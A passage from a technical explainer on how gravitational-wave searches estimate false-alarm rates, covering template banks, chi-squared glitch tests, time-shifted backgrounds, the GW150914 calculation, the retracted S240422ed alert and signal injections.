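Here $\tilde h(f)$ and $\tilde u(f)$ are the Fourier transforms of the strain data and the template, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The integral adds up the agreement between data and template over the frequencies that the search uses, from $f_1$ to $f_2$. The exponential shifts the template to time $t$, and the absolute value allows for a wave that arrives at any phase of its cycle. Dividing by the noise spectrum $S_n(f)$, the typical noise power at each frequency, gives quiet frequencies more weight than noisy ones.

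With the template's standard scaling, the chance that $\rho$ exceeds a value $x$ in Gaussian noise, at one moment and with one template, is $e^{-x^2/2}$. This chance is about one in four million for an SNR of 5.5 and about one in 80 trillion for an SNR of 8.

These figures are correct only if the noise spectrum $S_n$ is accurate. If the noise grows 10% larger in amplitude and the search keeps using the old spectrum, every SNR that noise produces is 10% too high, and noise reaches an SNR of 8 about 260 times as often as calculated. Detector noise is close to Gaussian over tens of seconds but drifts over longer periods, so the search programs keep re-measuring the spectrum from the data. This works because signals are so rare that nearly all of the data is noise.

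*Searching for gravitational waves from binary coalescence* (Babak, Biswas and colleagues, 2013) describes an older program that measured the spectrum separately for each block of 2,048 seconds. It divided the block into 15 overlapping segments and took the median power at each frequency, so a single glitch or real signal had little effect. *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (Usman, Nitz and colleagues, 2015) explains that PyCBC, the older program's successor, can use 127 shorter segments from the same length of data, which makes the estimate less erratic.

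### Template banks

The shape of a signal depends on the masses and spins of the two objects, which nobody knows in advance, so a search filters the data with a bank of templates. Masses and spins vary continuously, so a real signal will nearly always fall between templates and lose some SNR. The minimal match is the fraction of the SNR kept in the worst case. With a minimal match of 97%, at least one template recovers 97% or more of the SNR of any signal in the range the bank covers.

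SNR is inversely proportional to distance, so a 3% loss of SNR shortens the search's reach by 3%. The search then covers $0.97^3$, or 91%, of the volume that a perfect bank would cover. This is why the literature equates a 97% minimal match with a loss of roughly 10% of detections.

Spacing templates more closely takes more computation. On a simple grid, template spacing is proportional to the square root of the permitted loss. Raising the minimal match from 97% to 99% therefore triples the number of templates if only the two masses vary, and multiplies it by nine if two spins also vary. Croce, Demma and colleagues found in *Correlator Bank Detection of GW chirps* that beyond a certain density, extra templates do not significantly increase detections.

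The search that Babak and colleagues describe ignored spin and used about 6,000 templates for light binaries. Banks are now far larger. For *GWTC-5.0*, GstLAL used about 1.8 million templates, with total masses from about 2 to 610 times that of the Sun. Its minimal match was 97% for most of the range and 99% for the heaviest systems. MBTA used about 942,000 templates, with a permitted loss of 2% for pairs of neutron stars and up to 3.5% in some other parts of the bank. Both banks assume circular orbits and spins aligned with the orbital axis, so the searches are less sensitive to binaries with eccentric orbits or tilted spins.

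Neighbouring templates overlap and mostly retest the same noise, so a bank of 1.8 million templates provides fewer than 1.8 million independent tests at each moment. MBTA uses this overlap to reduce computation by splitting most of its templates at 80 Hz and building them from about 50,000 low-frequency and 20,000 high-frequency pieces.

It is less clear how far the overlap reduces the effective number of trials. Croce and colleagues proved that, in Gaussian noise, treating the templates as independent can only overstate the false-alarm probability. They describe the usual remedy, which is to multiply the number of templates by a factor below one. Babak and colleagues conservatively counted their 6,000 templates as a thousand independent trials. But *Impact of Higher Harmonics in Searching for Gravitational Waves* (2013) reports a test in which overlap hardly mattered. The researchers ran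 19,800 templates, with a minimal match of 97%, on 10,000 simulated stretches of noise, and were surprised that the highest SNRs agreed well with the formula for independent templates.

This is probably partly because overlap matters less for high peaks. On a two-dimensional grid with a 97% minimal match, adjacent templates match each other to about 94%. If noise pushes one to an SNR of 8, the other will average about 7.5 and reach 8 only about one time in ten. The disagreement also has little effect on the threshold, since near an SNR of 6, six times as many trials would raise the threshold needed by only 0.3. The searches measure their false-alarm rates by running the same bank on noise, so they don't rely on a theoretical count.

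### Removing bad data

If the noise were Gaussian, the search could stop here and rank every candidate by SNR. Babak and colleagues compared simulated Gaussian noise with a month of LIGO data from before the first detection. The largest SNRs among candidates seen in two detectors were about 7 or 8 in the simulated noise, but ran into the hundreds and even thousands in the real data. A signal would have to be about a hundred times closer to stand out in the real data, which would make detectable signals about a million times rarer.

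The first defence is to discard data known to be bad. Staff flag periods when the auxiliary channels show a disturbance, such as strong ground motion. The search leaves out the worst periods. In that month, it also discarded candidates from periods with a well-understood fault and separately analysed periods with a suspected fault. Removing all flagged periods would have cut the usable data from 1.2 million seconds to 1.0 million.

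A flag is unsafe if a real wave can set it off, because it would delete the events the search is looking for. To check, staff move the detector's mirrors to imitate a passing wave, then compare the share of these imitations the flag removes with the share of all data it removes.

Many loud glitches occur without a flag. Usman and colleagues describe one of unknown cause that produced SNRs of about 1,000. It also made the filter ring, producing false peaks with SNRs of about 10 for some eight seconds on either side. PyCBC handles such glitches by gating, or setting the data around the glitch to zero before filtering. Zeroing one second of data in this example removed the main peak and nearly all of the ringing.

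Gating can remove a real signal, because a strong enough signal from a pair of heavy black holes is also a short, loud burst. For *GWTC-5.0*, MBTA's gating removed less than 0.1% of each detector's data, and MBTA searched part of its mass range again without gating in case gating had removed a real merger.

### Checking the shape of a match

The filter multiplies the data by the template, so a large enough glitch can produce a high SNR even if it looks little like the template. *A χ² time-frequency discriminator for gravitational wave detection* (Allen, 2004) describes a test that grew out of listening to the data. When researchers played candidates from an early prototype detector as sound, many were plainly not mergers because they lacked the chirp of a merger, which rises from low to high frequencies.

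Allen's test splits the frequency range into $p$ bands, chosen so that a real signal should contribute equally to the SNR in each. If $\rho_j$ is the contribution from band $j$, then

$$\chi^2 = p\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\rho_j-\frac{\rho}{p}\right)^2$$

For a signal that matches the template, in Gaussian noise, the average $\chi^2$ is $p-1$ if the signal's phase is known and $2p-2$ if it is unknown, as in real searches. Neither average depends on the signal's strength. A glitch usually puts too much power into some bands and too little into others, which gives a much larger $\chi^2$.

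PyCBC uses the result to mark down the SNR. It first divides $\chi^2$ by its expected average to get the reduced value $\chi^2_r$, which should be about 1 for a signal. If $\chi^2_r$ is 1 or less, the SNR stays as it is. Otherwise the re-weighted SNR is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\rho}{\left[\left(1+(\chi^2_r)^3\right)/2\right]^{1/6}}$$

An older formula also raised a candidate's score when its $\chi^2$ was unusually small. Babak and colleagues report that this could push an ordinary noise event to the top of the list, so the later formula lowers the score for a large $\chi^2$ but doesn't raise it for a small one.

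Allen gives the contributions from four bands for a simulated signal in detector noise and for a real burst of noise. The last row below shows the burst scaled up tenfold, and the last column shows the result of PyCBC's formula for each row.

| Event | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | SNR | $\chi^2$ | Re-weighted SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated signal | 2.25 | 2.44 | 1.87 | 2.64 | 9.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
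| Noise burst | 0.23 | 0.84 | 5.57 | 2.33 | 9.0 | 68.4 | 2.1 |
| Burst, ten times as strong | 2.3 | 8.4 | 55.7 | 23.3 | 89.7 | 6,840 | 2.1 |

The signal and the original burst have nearly the same SNR, but the signal's power is spread evenly across the bands, while more than half of the burst's SNR is in one band. A true match would give a $\chi^2$ at least as large as the signal's 1.3 73% of the time, but would reach the burst's 68.4 only about once in 100 trillion tries. Dividing 68.4 by 3 gives the burst a reduced value of 22.8, which makes the denominator of the formula about 4.25 and lowers the SNR from 9.0 to 2.1. The latest PyCBC search drops anything below 4.

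The tenfold burst has nearly ten times the SNR of the signal but still ranks far below it, and no higher than the original burst. For a fixed shape, $\chi^2$ grows with the square of the SNR, so the penalty grows in step with the SNR and cancels the extra loudness, as a search with a heavy tail requires.

Real signals don't match their templates perfectly either, so a very loud one also receives some penalty. Allen showed that a signal with a small mismatch $\epsilon$ adds at most $2\epsilon\rho^2$ to the expected $\chi^2$. A 3% mismatch therefore adds at most $0.06\rho^2$, whereas the burst adds more than $0.8\rho^2$.

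In practice, using too many bands weakens the test, because a glitch spreads over many of them, which dilutes its effect on $\chi^2$. Babak and colleagues settled on 16 bands for light binaries, and PyCBC uses more bands for longer templates.

The $\chi^2$ test is weakest for short signals. The signal from a pair of neutron stars can stay in the detector's frequency range for about a minute, which leaves plenty of structure to check, but the signal from a pair of heavy black holes may last only a tenth of a second and look much like a blip glitch. *Effects of Data Quality Vetoes on a Search for Compact Binary Coalescences* (2017) found that the loudest surviving noise events in LIGO's first advanced observing run clustered in templates shorter than 0.1 seconds. Blips survived because they left no trace in the auxiliary channels, were too quiet for gating, and passed the $\chi^2$ test.

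*Distinguishing short duration noise transients in LIGO data* (Nitz, 2017) added a second test, for power at high frequencies, where a heavy merger should have almost none. This raised PyCBC's detection rate for mergers above 60 solar masses by about 20%. *Improved binary black hole searches through better discrimination against noise transients* (2022) reports that a refined test of the same kind further raised the true-positive rate, by about 6% for lighter black holes and about 3% for heavier ones. MBTA instead leaves out all templates shorter than 0.2 seconds, which limits its ability to detect the heaviest mergers.

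### Requiring two detectors to agree

A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light, so it takes at most 10 milliseconds to pass between the Hanford and Livingston detectors. PyCBC looks for peaks in the two detectors within 15 milliseconds of each other, which leaves 5 milliseconds for timing errors. Both peaks must also match the same template. Earlier searches required only similar masses, but Usman and colleagues found that requiring the same template made the search more sensitive.

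If the noise in the two detectors is independent, accidental pairs occur at a rate of

$$r_1 \times r_2 \times A$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates of noise peaks in each detector and $A$ is the width of the allowed range of time differences, here 30 milliseconds. With one blip an hour in each detector, two blips would coincide only about once in 14 years of joint observation.

Blips can also pair with ordinary fluctuations, which are much more common than blips. If each detector also had a weak noise peak every 100 seconds, blips would pair with weak peaks about five times a year, before the template requirement removed some of these pairs. This is why coincidence alone left candidates with SNRs in the thousands in the month that Babak and colleagues analysed. MBTA now rejects high-mass pairs in which one peak is weak and the other's score has been greatly reduced.

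With all the tests in place, the real noise in that month closely resembled simulated Gaussian noise. For light binaries, where the $\chi^2$ test works best, the search covered only 30% less volume than it would have in purely Gaussian noise.

Some searches now also accept candidates from a single detector, which helps when the others are switched off, but they apply stricter criteria to these candidates. PyCBC accepts them only from templates longer than 0.3 seconds, which excludes most of the shapes that blips resemble.

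### Ranking and clustering

Depending on its settings, a search can return a candidate every few seconds, while detectable signals arrive only a few times a week. The order of the list therefore matters a great deal. PyCBC originally ranked pairs by

$$\hat\rho_c = \sqrt{\hat\rho_1^2+\hat\rho_2^2}$$

Ranking candidates by the sum of the two detectors' squared SNRs makes sense for Gaussian noise, where the chance of two independent peaks is $e^{-\rho_1^2/2}\times e^{-\rho_2^2/2}$ and so depends only on that sum. It works less well for real noise, because the significance of a score depends on the template. A re-weighted SNR of 8 is much more likely to be noise in a short template, which blips often trigger, than in a long one. At first, PyCBC handled this by sorting candidates into three classes by template length, comparing each candidate only with noise from its own class, and applying a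 trials factor of three.

The newer approach is to rank candidates by an estimate of the likelihood ratio, the same ratio of signal density to noise density as in the local false discovery rate, but with many measurements in place of a single score. The core of PyCBC's version, for two detectors, is

$$R = \ln\left(\frac{V}{A\,r_1 r_2}\times\frac{p(\Omega\mid S)}{p(\Omega\mid N)}\right)$$

The product $A\,r_1r_2$ is the accidental rate from before, except that $r_1$ and $r_2$ are now the noise rates for this template at the re-weighted SNR observed in each detector. $V$ is proportional to the volume of space in which the detectors could have detected such a source at the time, so it represents the expected rate of signals. $\Omega$ is the set of differences between the detectors in arrival time, phase and amplitude. The last fraction compares how probable those differences are for a signal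 ($S$) and for noise ($N$). For example, Hanford and Livingston are almost aligned, so a real wave is unlikely to be very loud in one and faint in the other.

For *GWTC-5.0*, PyCBC added a term that favours candidates with masses and spins like those of known mergers, and another that lowers a candidate's rank when auxiliary channels suggest a glitch. The second term replaces some of the old flags, so a strong candidate from a period of poor data can now be kept at a lower rank.

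These densities and rates are all estimates. If they are poor, the search ranks some signals too low and misses them. The false-alarm rate can still be right if the noise used to measure it goes through the same formula. The same would hold for a judge's score in a log of transcripts, which can rank the transcripts usefully without being a true probability.

A single gravitational wave or glitch can trigger hundreds of neighbouring templates and so appear on the list many times. The final step, clustering, keeps only the highest-ranked candidate in each time window. GstLAL uses an 8-second window, and PyCBC typically uses a 10-second one. Without clustering, false alarms would come in bunches, and the formula that converts a false-alarm rate into a probability would be wrong. However, clustering can discard a real signal that arrives within a few seconds of a loud glitch.

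## How time-shifted data measure the false-alarm rate

A ranked list shows which candidates look best, but not how often noise alone would produce one as good. Searchers can't shield a detector from gravitational waves to record its noise separately, so they compare data that two detectors, Hanford and Livingston, recorded at different times. A wave reaches both detectors almost at once, so any match between data from different times is due to chance. The rate of these chance matches is an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

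### Shifting, pairing and counting

Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*, describe how PyCBC applied this idea to LIGO's first detection. The program filters each detector's data once with every template, and records a trigger wherever the SNR in that detector peaks above 5.5. It then builds the background in four steps:

1. Add a time shift, such as 0.1 seconds, to the time of every trigger from one detector.
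2. Pair triggers from the two detectors by the same rules as in the real search.
3. Rank and cluster the pairs, again as in the real search.
4. Store the list and repeat with shifts of 0.2 seconds, 0.3 seconds and so on.

The two triggers from a real wave can't pair with each other in these lists, because even the shortest shift is longer than the search's 15-millisecond window. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) treats the data as a ring. Triggers shifted past the end wrap around to the start, so every shift covers the same amount of data.

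Each shift therefore imitates one more observing run in which no wave appears in both detectors. If the real run lasts a time $T$ and the shifts go up in steps of $\delta$, there are $T/\delta$ shifts of length $T$, and the total background time is

$$T_b = \frac{T^2}{\delta}$$

If $n_b$ noise candidates in all those shifts rank at least as high as a real candidate, its false-alarm rate is $n_b/T_b$.

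Because $T$ is squared, a short stretch of data gives a long background. *PyCBC Live* (2018) describes a version of the program that searches data as they arrive and stores only the last five hours or so of triggers. With steps of 0.1 seconds, five hours give 103 years of background, so the program can measure false-alarm rates down to about one per 100 years.

To get the probability that noise produces at least one such candidate during the run, PyCBC uses

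$$P = 1-\exp\left(-T\,\frac{1+n_b}{T_b}\right)$$

This is the earlier conversion, $1-e^{-\text{FAR}\times T}$, with 1 added to the count. Without the 1, a candidate that ranked above the whole background would get a probability of zero, which no finite amount of data can justify. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (Capano, Dent and colleagues, 2016) derives the formula from ranks. If a candidate is noise, it is equally likely to have any rank in a list of $N_b$ noise candidates, so the chance that $n_b$ or fewer rank above it is $(1+n_b)/N_b$.

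### Which looks the count already includes

The shifted triggers come from the same templates as the real ones, and the shifted pairs go through the same windows, tests and ranking. A bank of 250,000 templates gives noise 250,000 chances to produce a high score at each moment, in the shifted runs as well as the real one, so $n_b$ already includes the high scores that result from searching many templates. It also reflects the overlap between templates, so the search doesn't need a separate estimate of the effective number of trials. The search also scans over time, which $T$ in the formula accounts for.

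The false-alarm rate measured from time-shifted data already accounts for the number of templates, so multiplying by that number would correct for it twice. For the first detection of gravitational waves, the extra multiplication would have raised the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from one in 203,000 years to more than one a year.

Searchers need a separate trials factor only when a candidate's background leaves out some parts of the search where a false alarm could have occurred. PyCBC sorted its templates into three classes by length and compared each candidate only with the background from its own class. It therefore applied a trials factor of three, because noise in each of the other two classes had the same chance of producing an event equally extreme for that class.

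Dividing candidates into classes can lower a detection's false-alarm rate even after the trials factor is applied. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott 2016), the discovery paper, also reports a search for short bursts of any shape. The search sorted candidates into three classes, one of them for bursts whose frequency rises with time. The first detection fell in that class and ranked above every noise candidate in 67,400 years of the class's background. With a trials factor of three for the three classes, its false-alarm rate was below one in 22,500 years. When the analysts merged the rising class with the class for miscellaneous bursts, the trials factor fell to two, but four noise candidates now ranked at least as high as the detection. The rate rose to $4 \times 2/67{,}400$ per year, or one in about 8,400 years.

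Separate searches need a factor for the same reason, because several programs send alerts to astronomers and each produces its own false alarms. *PyCBC Live Search for Compact Binary Mergers* (2026) explains that during the latest observing run, an alert from a merger search counted as significant if its false-alarm rate was below one per $N$ months, where $N$ depended on the number of active merger searches. Together, the searches should then produce about one significant false alarm a month. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert products and their performance* (2023) gives the 2023 limit as one per five months.

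Catalogue results usually leave this factor out. *Search for Compact Binary Coalescences with Sub-solar Mass Components* (2026), which looked for objects lighter than the Sun, reports a candidate from December 2024 with a false-alarm probability of 0.27%. But the collaboration had by then produced 14 sets of results from such searches, using up to three programs in each run. If their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one of the 14 sets would contain a false alarm at least this significant is about 4%. The paper says the exact factor is hard to determine and gives it as "around an order of magnitude".

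Time shifts also can't account for versions of a search that researchers tried and dropped. Abbott and colleagues dealt with this by choosing PyCBC's settings using data from before the period they searched, and by freezing all tuning once the live searches had found the event.

### The calculation for GW150914

That first detection is called GW150914 after its date, 14 September 2015. The search covered 38.6 days, and both detectors were running together for 18.4 of them. Discarding data from periods of hardware failure or unstable operation left 17.5 days. PyCBC also dropped flagged periods and any stretch of running shorter than 2,064 seconds, which left 16 days.

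| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observing time, $T$ | 384 × 3,600 s | 1.38 million s |
| Number of shifts | $T$ / 0.1 s | 13.8 million |
| Background time, $T_b$ | $T^2$ / 0.1 s | about 606,000 years |
| Limit for one class | 1 / 608,000 years | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ a year |
| Limit for three classes | 3 / 608,000 years | 1 in 203,000 years |
| False-alarm probability | 384 hours × the line above | $2 \times 10^{-7}$, or 5.1σ |

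The published background time is 608,000 years. The small difference from 606,000 is presumably because 16 days is a rounded figure.

The result is a limit because no noise candidate in any of the three classes ranked as high as the event. After the $\chi^2$ penalty, the event had an SNR of 19.5 at Hanford and 13.3 at Livingston, which combine to 23.6. Each was the loudest trigger in its detector. A shifted pair can contain one of them but not both, so no shifted pair could reach 23.6. An event twice as strong would have had the same limit, because only more observing time can lower the limit.

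The second-best candidate, from 12 October 2015, had a combined SNR of 9.6 and a false-alarm rate, measured from the background, of one per 2.3 years. That rate implies that roughly 88,000 noise candidates in its class ranked at least as high. Noise had a 2% chance of producing a candidate ranked at least that high in 16 days, and Abbott and colleagues didn't claim the October candidate as a detection.

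### When the noise isn't independent or stable

Time shifts measure how often unrelated disturbances coincide by chance. If one disturbance reaches both detectors, it causes a coincidence in the real data, but the shift separates the two recordings of it, so the coincidence is absent from the background estimate. The estimated false-alarm rate is then too low. Hanford used to house two detectors, which shared ground and buildings. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* warns that for this pair, shifting removed known correlations in the noise and so understated the rate of false coincidences.

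Detectors 3,000 km apart share much less noise, but time shifts cannot prove that they share none, so other evidence is needed. For GW150914, staff tested how the detectors responded to deliberate magnetic, radio, acoustic and mechanical disturbances, and then checked the environmental sensors. The discovery paper by Abbott reports that nothing the sensors recorded during the second containing the signal could explain more than 6% of its strain. A dedicated search for disturbances that could affect both sites at once found nothing significant.

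The noise also has to be reasonably stable, because most of the shifts are hours or days long. Suppose each detector spends half its time in a noisy state with ten times as many glitches as in its quiet state. If bad weather makes both detectors noisy together, the real rate of accidental pairs is proportional to the average of $10 \times 10$ and $1 \times 1$, which is 50.5. Long shifts pair the two detectors' states at random, which gives $5.5 \times 5.5$, or about 30, so the estimated background is about 40% too low. If one detector is always noisy while the other is quiet, the real rate is proportional to 10, and the estimate is about three times the real rate.

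A false-alarm rate that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular night. Using only recent data helps, but it shortens the background. *PyCBC Live* tested five-hour stretches from the first observing run separately. Apart from a few outliers, the score that corresponded to one false alarm every two months stayed between 8.55 and 8.75, so the noise was fairly steady in that run.

*Data analysis challenges in transient gravitational-wave astronomy* (2012) recommends time shifts much longer than both the travel time between detectors and the time over which the noise stays correlated, which it puts at seconds. Steps of 0.1 seconds look too short by that standard, but Abbott and colleagues argued that only the travel time and the templates' own correlation time, about a millisecond, mattered for their counts. They tested this by comparing the numbers of noise candidates scoring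 above 9 in consecutive shifts. If the counts were independent, the differences between them would have a variance of 2 on the scale they used, and the measured variance was 1.996. This is good evidence that neighbouring shifts gave independent counts, though it doesn't test whether the two detectors' noise was independent.

A more basic limit is that all 608,000 years of background came from 16 days of data. Shifting only pairs the same triggers in new ways. A kind of glitch that occurs once a year would probably be missing from those 16 days, and so from all 13.8 million shifts. *On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) shows that, for the same reason, the error in the estimated rate stops shrinking after a certain number of shifts.

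Capano and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the error. If about $N$ triggers in each detector are loud enough to matter, the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{2N}$, however many pairs they form. With 100 such triggers in each detector, there are up to 10,000 loud pairs. The rule gives an error of 7%, whereas treating the pairs as independent events would give 1%. For the rarest and loudest noise, where $N$ is one or two, the error is comparable to the estimate itself.

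### Real signals in the background

A gravitational wave's triggers in the two detectors can't pair with each other in shifted data, but each can still pair with noise in the other detector. GW150914's triggers did this many times and produced a long tail in the background. Such pairs make the background estimate too high, which raises the false-alarm rates assigned to real signals.

The obvious remedy is to remove every trigger that is part of a coincidence before shifting the data. To test whether this is safe, Capano and colleagues invented noise distributions, some simple and some with awkward tails, so they could calculate the exact false-alarm probability of any candidate. They used these distributions to simulate 14 experiments of 100,000 observing runs each. A run had about 10,000 triggers in each detector, about ten accidental coincidences, and between zero and three signals on average.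 Three teams who didn't know the distributions estimated the false-alarm probability of the best candidate in every run, once with all triggers kept and once with coincident triggers removed.

The three teams' methods agreed well with one another, and the choice of method mattered much less than whether coincident triggers were kept or removed. In runs that contained only noise, keeping all triggers gave the right number of small probabilities, but removing the coincident ones gave too many. Estimates of $10^{-4}$ or less then occurred about three times as often as they should have with most of the noise distributions, and about seven times as often with the one modelled on real detector data.

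A single loud glitch shows why. In these simulations, a given trigger had about one chance in 1,000 of pairing with noise in the other detector. Usually the glitch doesn't pair, so it stays in the background as evidence that noise can be that loud. When it does pair, it becomes the best candidate, and the removal rule deletes it from the background, along with the evidence that noise could have produced the candidate.

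Removal gave estimates that were correct on average when signals weren't too common, but most were too low and a few were far too high. For true probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, with few or no signals, the typical estimate was 10 to 100 times too small. Keeping everything erred in the safer direction, with average estimates up to about ten times too high.

Keeping all triggers is the more cautious method, but it found at least as many signals as removal did at the same rate of false positives. It found about 10% more in one experiment with rare signals, and the two methods did equally well when nearly every run contained a signal. Capano and colleagues recommended keeping all triggers for the first detection, and Abbott and colleagues did so. The simulations used a single template, so removal will start to fail at different probabilities in a real search, though the mechanism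 should be the same.

Neither method works for a wave that is loud in one detector and too faint to register in the other. Its trigger belongs to no coincidence, so neither method removes it, and it outranks everything else in the shifted data. In one experiment with frequent signals, about 500 of the 100,000 runs contained such a trigger. The best candidate in those runs got a probability of about $10^{-3}$, whatever its true significance.

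PyCBC has since used a compromise, which *Extending the PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary mergers* (2020) describes. The program assesses candidates in order, starting with the highest ranked, and keeps each candidate's own triggers in the background while assessing it. If the candidate counts as a confident detection, the program deletes all triggers within one second of it before assessing lower-ranked candidates. Abbott and colleagues had already treated the October 2015 candidate this way, measuring it against a background without GW150914. Hundreds of signals are now known, and a search that never removed any would have a badly inflated background.

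### Going beyond the measured background

GstLAL uses triggers that appear in only one detector while others are running, rather than time shifts. It treats these triggers as noise because a gravitational wave should usually show up in more than one detector. For each trigger it records the SNR and $\xi^2$, which measures how much the rise and fall of the SNR around its peak differs from what the template predicts. It groups these values by sets of about 1,000 similar templates and smooths each group's values into a continuous distribution.

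*New Methods for Offline GstLAL Analyses* (Joshi, Tsukada and colleagues, 2025) describes how GstLAL then simulates noise candidates. It draws random values of SNR and $\xi^2$ from these distributions, assigns each draw a random template, arrival time and phase, and ranks the simulated candidates with the same formula as the real ones. Each draw takes little computation, so GstLAL can generate enough of them to cover the far tail and assign false-alarm rates well below one per observing run. The method works less well at low ranks, so there GstLAL uses the distribution of the real candidates, nearly all of which are noise.

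For GW150914, this gave a false-alarm probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$, about 15,000 times smaller than PyCBC's limit. This smaller figure assumes that noise is equally likely to appear in any template within a group. Abbott and colleagues couldn't rule out that some templates pick up more noise than their neighbours. When they treated every template as its own group, the smallest probability the method could give rose to about $10^{-8}$. They published PyCBC's limit as the official figure.

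Signals can contaminate this background too. A loud wave may match one group of templates well enough to appear in both detectors, but match a neighbouring group so poorly that it appears in only one. GstLAL then counts the single-detector trigger as noise. *Background Filter* (2023) describes a fix that records the triggers within a 10-second window around a significant event so that a user can subtract them. *Improved ranking statistics of the GstLAL inspiral search for compact binary coalescences* (2023) explains that a person makes that decision because automatic removal could delete real noise, the danger Capano and colleagues had measured.

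*Improving the background estimation technique in the GstLAL inspiral pipeline* (Chan, Cannon and colleagues, 2020) estimates the background by running the templates backwards in time. Real mergers match a reversed template poorly, while noise should match it about as often as it matches the original. In a test on neutron-star mergers, signals did not contaminate the background estimate even when one arrived every 20 seconds.

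Candidates from a single detector are harder still, because there is nothing to shift against, and searchers have to extend a curve fitted to low-ranked noise. A simple choice is an exponential,

$$R(x) = R_0\,e^{-\alpha(x-x_0)}$$

where $R(x)$ is the rate of noise candidates with a score above $x$, $R_0$ is the rate above the score $x_0$ where the fit begins, and $\alpha$ is how steeply the rate falls.

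Suppose half a year of data contains 1,000 noise candidates above $x_0$, a rate of 2,000 a year. At a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 years, the curve has fallen by a factor of two million. A 10% error in $\alpha$ would make that rate wrong by a factor of about four, which is tolerable. It would be much worse if the real noise stopped following the curve. The loudest noise candidate in half a year of data has a rate of around two a year, so the last factor of 2,000 is extrapolated from the curve with no data to check it, and a rare type of glitch could easily appear in that range.

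PyCBC therefore never assigns a single-detector candidate a false-alarm rate below one per 1,000 years, however high it scores. *GWTC-5.0* lists no rate below one per 100,000 years for any program or candidate. This second limit is meant to make the programs' rates comparable, and it doesn't guarantee that a rate just above it is accurate.

### The alert that lost its significance

On 22 April 2024, twelve days into a new part of the observing run, GstLAL reported the candidate S240422ed. Its entry in GraceDB, the collaboration's public database of candidates, gives a false-alarm rate of one per 102,380 years (*S240422ed*, 2024). PyCBC's live search also found the event but gave a rate of one per 35 days, about a million times higher. The alert reported GstLAL's rate and a probability of more than 99% that a neutron star had merged with a black hole.

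Such mergers may produce visible light, and astronomers have only days to look for it. *Limits on the Ejecta Mass During the Search for Kilonovae* (2025) calls the response to S240422ed the most intensive follow-up of the observing run up to that time. Astronomers searched for neutrinos and for light at nearly all wavelengths from gamma rays to radio waves. They found 46 possible counterparts but could not confirm any of them. *J-GEM near-infrared follow-up observations of the gravitational wave event S240422ed* (2025) reports that the Subaru telescope in Hawaii started observing 7.8 hours after the event and covered 206 galaxies over two nights.

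On 3 July, LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA (2024) announced that GstLAL's estimate had changed after the program added later data to its background, and that the probability that the event was noise was now 93%. *GWTC-5.0* explains that the new background included noise triggers with values of SNR and $\xi^2$ close to the candidate's, in a region that had previously been sparse. GstLAL had estimated that noise was very rare in that region, but it hadn't collected enough data to support that estimate.

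Sources disagree about which search pipeline produced the final false-alarm rate of one per 35 days. The July notice attributes it to PyCBC's original estimate, which was the lowest remaining after GstLAL's estimate rose. *GWTC-5.0* presents it as GstLAL's revised rate. In both accounts, the final rate was about a million times higher than the one in the alert.

Other alerts besides S240422ed also lost significance. *GWTC-5.0* lists 11 significant alerts that nobody had retracted but for which no program found a false-alarm rate below one per year in the later, full analysis. It describes other GstLAL alerts that lost their significance when the background estimate became more accurate.

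*Search for Compact Binary Coalescences with Sub-solar Mass Components* reports that the candidate appeared again when GstLAL searched the same data with a different bank of templates. GstLAL gave it a false-alarm rate of 0.015 a year, or one per 67 years. The false-alarm probability was 1.1%, or about 14% after allowing for the 14 sets of results. The other two programs found nothing at that time that stood out from noise. The data from both LIGO detectors had been unsteady, and the Hanford trigger looked like ordinary noise. When analysed alone, Hanford's data and those of Virgo, the third detector, were each consistent with no signal. The collaboration concluded that the candidate was consistent with noise.

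## What planted signals and published catalogues show about false-alarm figures

Time shifts measure how often noise produces a good candidate, but not how many real signals a search misses, so searchers plant signals in the data and count how many the search fails to find. They also estimate how common real signals are to work out which candidates are probably real, because a false-alarm rate isn't the chance that a particular candidate is noise. The latest catalogue gives the results of four search programs side by side.

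### Measuring what a search misses

An injection is a simulated signal that searchers plant in real data to test whether the search finds it. They know where every injection is, so the fraction that the search recovers is its recall for signals of that kind.

Recall alone isn't very informative here, because most mergers are too far away for any search to detect. Searchers therefore convert it into a volume of space multiplied by a time, written $\langle VT\rangle$. Suppose they scatter 100,000 simulated mergers evenly through 100 cubic gigaparsecs (a gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light years) and one year of data, and the search recovers 3,000. Its recall is 3%, so it performs as well as a search that catches every merger in 3 cubic gigaparsecs for a year. If mergers happen at a rate $\mathcal{R}$ per unit of volume and time, the search should detect

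$$\hat N = \langle VT\rangle\,\mathcal{R}$$

A search that found 90 real mergers would imply a merger rate of 30 per cubic gigaparsec per year, and about 2,900 missed mergers in the same region. The population study that accompanies *GWTC-5.0* estimates the rate for pairs of black holes at between 27.5 and 49.4 in the same units.

All four search programs used for the catalogue processed the same injections, or planted signals. The methods paper for *GWTC-5.0* explains that the injections were far more frequent than real signals, so that the fraction recovered could be measured precisely. The programs estimated their background from the data without injections, because thousands of planted signals would have contaminated the estimate.

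Injections measure recall only for the kinds of signals that somebody thought to simulate. The injected signals were all mergers with circular orbits, so they don't measure how often the search misses binaries with elongated orbits. Harmful transcripts that a developer plants in a log have the same limitation.

Searchers also take shortcuts with injections. GstLAL and PyCBC used only the templates near each injection's known mass, and GstLAL filtered only about six seconds of data around each injection. The methods paper reports that these shortcuts make no significant difference to the measured sensitivity. But a test run this way leaves out much of the real search, including the people who decide which candidates to believe.

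### The blind injection of 2010

The LIGO and Virgo collaborations tested their analysts during the observing run of July 2009 to October 2010. The analysts agreed in advance that a few colleagues could secretly plant signals. LIGO explained at the time that there could be zero, one or more planted signals, and that the number would stay in an envelope until the searches were complete. Because the number could be zero, nobody could assume that a strong candidate was planted.

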